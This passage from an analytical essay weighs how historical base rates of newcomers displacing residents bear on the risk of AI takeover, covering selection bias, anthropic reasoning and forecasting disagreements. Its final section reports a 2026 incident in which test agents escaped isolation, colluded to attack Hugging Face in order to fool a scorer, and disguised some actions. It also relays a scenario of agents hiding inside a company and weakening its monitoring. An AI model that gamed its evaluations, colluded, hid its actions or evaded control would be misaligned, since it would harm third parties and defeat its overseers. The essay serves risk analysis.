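The analyst therefore needs to know whether past failures had a common cause. If ten expeditions failed because of unrelated accidents, an eleventh may well succeed, but if the same obstacle stopped all ten, further attempts of the same kind add little risk while that obstacle remains. Obstacles can disappear, however. Europeans had been mostly confined to the African coast until the late nineteenth century, when the obstacles that kept them there disappeared. If AI systems currently can't take over because they need people to run power stations and make computer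 chips, thousands of failed attempts would be little evidence of how high the risk will be once that dependence ends.

Residents can also learn from failed attempts. If each failure led people to halve the next attempt's chance of success, starting from 10%, the total risk would stay below 19% however many attempts followed. If AI systems improved faster than the defences, the chance of success per attempt would rise instead.

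A single average doesn't show these differences. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advises policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against. In this example, someone who knows that every attempt has a 10% chance and someone who can't tell whether the chance is 0% or 20% would give the same probability for one attempt, but would answer those two questions differently.

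### A larger advantage than any before

Another reply is that advanced AI might have a larger advantage over humans than any past newcomer had over a resident. The completed turnovers would then be a closer comparison than the full set of contacts, because they may be the cases where newcomers had the largest advantages.

The model of a rare newcomer supports the first half of this argument. Suppose each newcomer in a very large population leaves a Poisson-distributed number of offspring. A single newcomer with a 1% advantage founds a lasting lineage about 2% of the time. The chance rises to 18% with a 10% advantage, and to 80% for a newcomer that leaves twice as many offspring as a resident. A base rate drawn from newcomers with small advantages would therefore be far too low for a newcomer with a very large one.

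However, an analyst would have to show that the advantage is that large, using measurements made before the outcome, such as how well AI systems plan, persuade and operate equipment, how quickly and cheaply they can be copied, and how long they can keep running without human help. The analyst would also need comparable measurements for past newcomers, which are difficult to get because steel swords, larger brains and faster software have no common unit. An AI system may also be far better than people at most tasks but still depend on them for a few essential ones.

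Outcomes can't replace these measurements. If Pizarro's victory is the only evidence that he had a large advantage, the claim that large advantages lead to victory is true by definition and can't predict anything. We also can't infer an advantage from the way winners rise, because in the standard genetic model the rise looks the same whether they had an advantage or an equally large disadvantage.

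Agreement about general ability may not settle the matter either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a study in which 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics debated the risk for eight weeks in 2023. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100 (the median probability was 88% among the concerned and 90% among the skeptics). Yet the concerned group's final median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by then was 20%, while the skeptics' was 0.12%. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a "long tail" of tasks would still require humans. The groups therefore disagreed more about whether AI's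 advantage would be enough to cause a catastrophe than about whether AI would have an advantage.

### Extinctions that nobody recorded

Records often omit failed newcomers, but they also omit some residents that newcomers eliminated. The estimate that colonisation destroyed about 75% of known Indigenous societies in Brazil excludes any that disappeared before anyone wrote about them. If such cases are common, the recorded rate of replacement is too low. The reporting filter formula also applies here.

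Human extinction is a more unusual case because no human could record it afterwards. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would destroy all observers. The title refers to the histories that nobody could be alive to observe.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, reconstructs their main example. In each period, a potentially fatal event such as a supervolcanic eruption occurs with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. In histories where life has survived so far, eruptions occur in a smaller share of periods:

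PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 50% and Q = 10%, this share is 1/11, or about 9%. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the frequency that survivors would typically observe.

Thomas argues that survivors would be wrong to multiply the observed frequency by 5.5, because survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose that survivors find one eruption in 11 periods. If the true chance per period were 50%, life would have had only a 0.14% chance of surviving all 11, compared with 39% if the true chance were 1/11. Survival is therefore about 280 times more likely at the lower rate. Given survival, finding exactly one eruption is about 4 times more likely at the higher rate. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by a factor of about 72.

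The full calculation shows why the correction disappears. If there were k eruptions in n periods and life survived them all, the probability of that history is proportional to

P^k (1 − P)^(n − k) Q^k

The last factor does not contain P, so it does not affect which value of P fits best. That value is k/n, the observed frequency, just as it would be for heads in a series of coin flips.

Thomas distinguishes this from ordinary survivorship bias with an example about diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing from the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had chosen the ten at random in their youth, and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Studies of completed turnovers resemble the search for centenarians, because researchers choose the cases by their outcomes. Thomas argues that we can't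 assume humanity's view of its own past has the same flaw.

Thomas assumes that people should match their expectations to known chances without adjusting for how many observers each outcome would produce. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world imply otherwise, and he expects the assumption to be controversial. But his calculation is a strong reason not to raise a base rate just because nobody could have recorded the worst outcome.

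Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, their correction would apply only to takeovers that left nobody alive. People who survived under AI control could still record what happened, and humans can study the extinction of mammoths or Neanderthals from outside. The absence of an AI takeover so far is also weak evidence about the future because earlier systems were less capable. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that survival until 2100 would barely distinguish a forecast of 3% from one of 0.4%. Survival would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.03.

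### Mechanisms and frequencies

Some people think the case for AI risk has always rested on mechanisms rather than frequencies. For example, a capable system might pursue a goal that conflicts with human wishes and gain power because power helps with almost any goal. If they are right, counting cases of squirrels or conquistadors would not affect the argument.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a version of this view in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Taking the outside view means predicting from similar past cases and ignoring the details of the new one. Yudkowsky accepts that this works well for predicting when students will finish an essay. They expect to finish ten days before the deadline but finish one day before, as they did last time. He thinks the method works here because the new essay resembles the past ones as closely as they resemble each other, and much the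 same forces affect them all. He compares this to drawing many balls from one barrel.

Yudkowsky denies that self-improving AI belongs to any such set of similar cases. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with earlier accelerations in growth, such as farming and industry, and calculated that the economy might next double every week or two. Another writer compared it with failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky says that, if pressed, he would compare it with the origin of life and the start of deliberate design by humans. Because each comparison gives a different forecast, he prefers to reason about causes and make weak, qualitative predictions.

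The historical evidence supports part of his criticism. Rates of replacement differ greatly between yeast, birds and empires, so past contacts are not draws from one population either. Knowing the causes at work can also allow predictions that past outcomes alone can't support. For example, someone who knew that pine martens prey on grey squirrels could have anticipated the greys' retreat in parts of Ireland.

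But causal arguments can omit failures too. The model of language death had a plausible mechanism but left out people who speak both languages. A mechanism shows how a newcomer could win, but how likely that is depends on how often something interrupts the process. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson says that the two approaches differ in degree. He asks how well grounded concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" are, and how well other people's predictions based on these concepts have fared.

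*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the two men's debate about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself. It concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better" at prediction, although the result depends on how much weight each topic gets. A commenter on the review recommends postponing judgment on most of the questions because the main events in dispute have not happened. Hanson's slight lead is therefore poor evidence about which method is better for predicting a takeover.

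The skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study gave a more general answer. They doubted that long theoretical arguments are useful for forecasting, because such an argument can fail at any step. If a takeover required six independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the total chance would be only 26%. But a commenter on the study notes that the concerned group applied the same reasoning to survival, arguing that it requires many things to go right. If ten independent safeguards were all necessary and each had a 95% chance of working, there would be a 40% chance that at least one failed. Multiplying probabilities cannot settle the dispute until the two sides agree on whether takeover or survival requires more steps.

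The concerned group relied on history as well as mechanisms. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, it started from the assumption that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Both assumptions are about how often something happens, so selection bias matters for both.

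The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The skeptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would have severe effects over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group's median was 40%. These outcomes are broader than an existential catastrophe, so the figures are not directly comparable with the forecasts for 2100, but they show that people can give a low estimate for this century and still be seriously concerned about the long run.

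The skeptics also said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would do more to change their minds than further theory. One of the most informative tests was whether METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the study could not establish how the warning signs were correlated. Several alarming results might share one cause, and they would then provide less evidence than the same number of independent results.

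### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents could carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. If an unsuccessful expedition counts as a contact event, this attack might seem to count as a failed takeover.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR. They report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained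 them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. That makes the incident a serious failure of control, but cheating on a test is not the same as seeking lasting power over people. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on AI tools, which they acknowledge were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

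Whether the attack counts depends on how the reference class is defined. A list of expeditions that set out to conquer territory would exclude it, because the agents had a different aim. Lists of introduced species ignore intentions, since animals such as squirrels don't plan to replace other species. But by that standard, every AI system that people use would be a newcomer, and the enormous number of harmless contacts would bring the rate of takeover close to zero, just as including hundreds of other primates made humans look harmless to mammoths.

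Many of the attack's agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The case is therefore also censored, and scoring it as a failure would count an interruption as a defeat.

The number of attempts is also unclear. The earlier formula, which adds half a success and half a failure, gives an estimated success rate of 25% if the 700 agents count as one failed attempt and 0.07% if they count as 700. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the chance of takeover. The agents were not independent, because they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents could understand each other's terse messages partly because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Such agents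 may all fail for the same reason, but they can also do things together that none could do alone.

The best case for treating the incident as a precedent comes from Cotra, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* compares the incident with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents altered tests or looked up answers. Relative to that, Cotra says, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do so within six months. The hidden agents could then recruit more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its work.

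Cotra's percentage is her impression of how far behaviour has moved, not a probability. She acknowledges that these agents were not trying very hard to be secretive or to pursue a long-term plan. One reader doubts that most routes to takeover would be available within six months, and another interprets her forecast as applying only to the first step, the hidden operation. The attack is good evidence that agents can cooperate against the wishes of the people running them, but much weaker evidence about the later steps, which these agents did not attempt.

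The incident also shows how records of AI behaviour could become biased. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained actions that agents had disguised, mostly in small and obvious tests. More skilful concealment would have been harder to find. Because people can record only the operations they detect, including those they stop, lists of known incidents may make AI agents look less successful than they are. This is the opposite of the bias in histories of conquest, which make conquerors look more successful.
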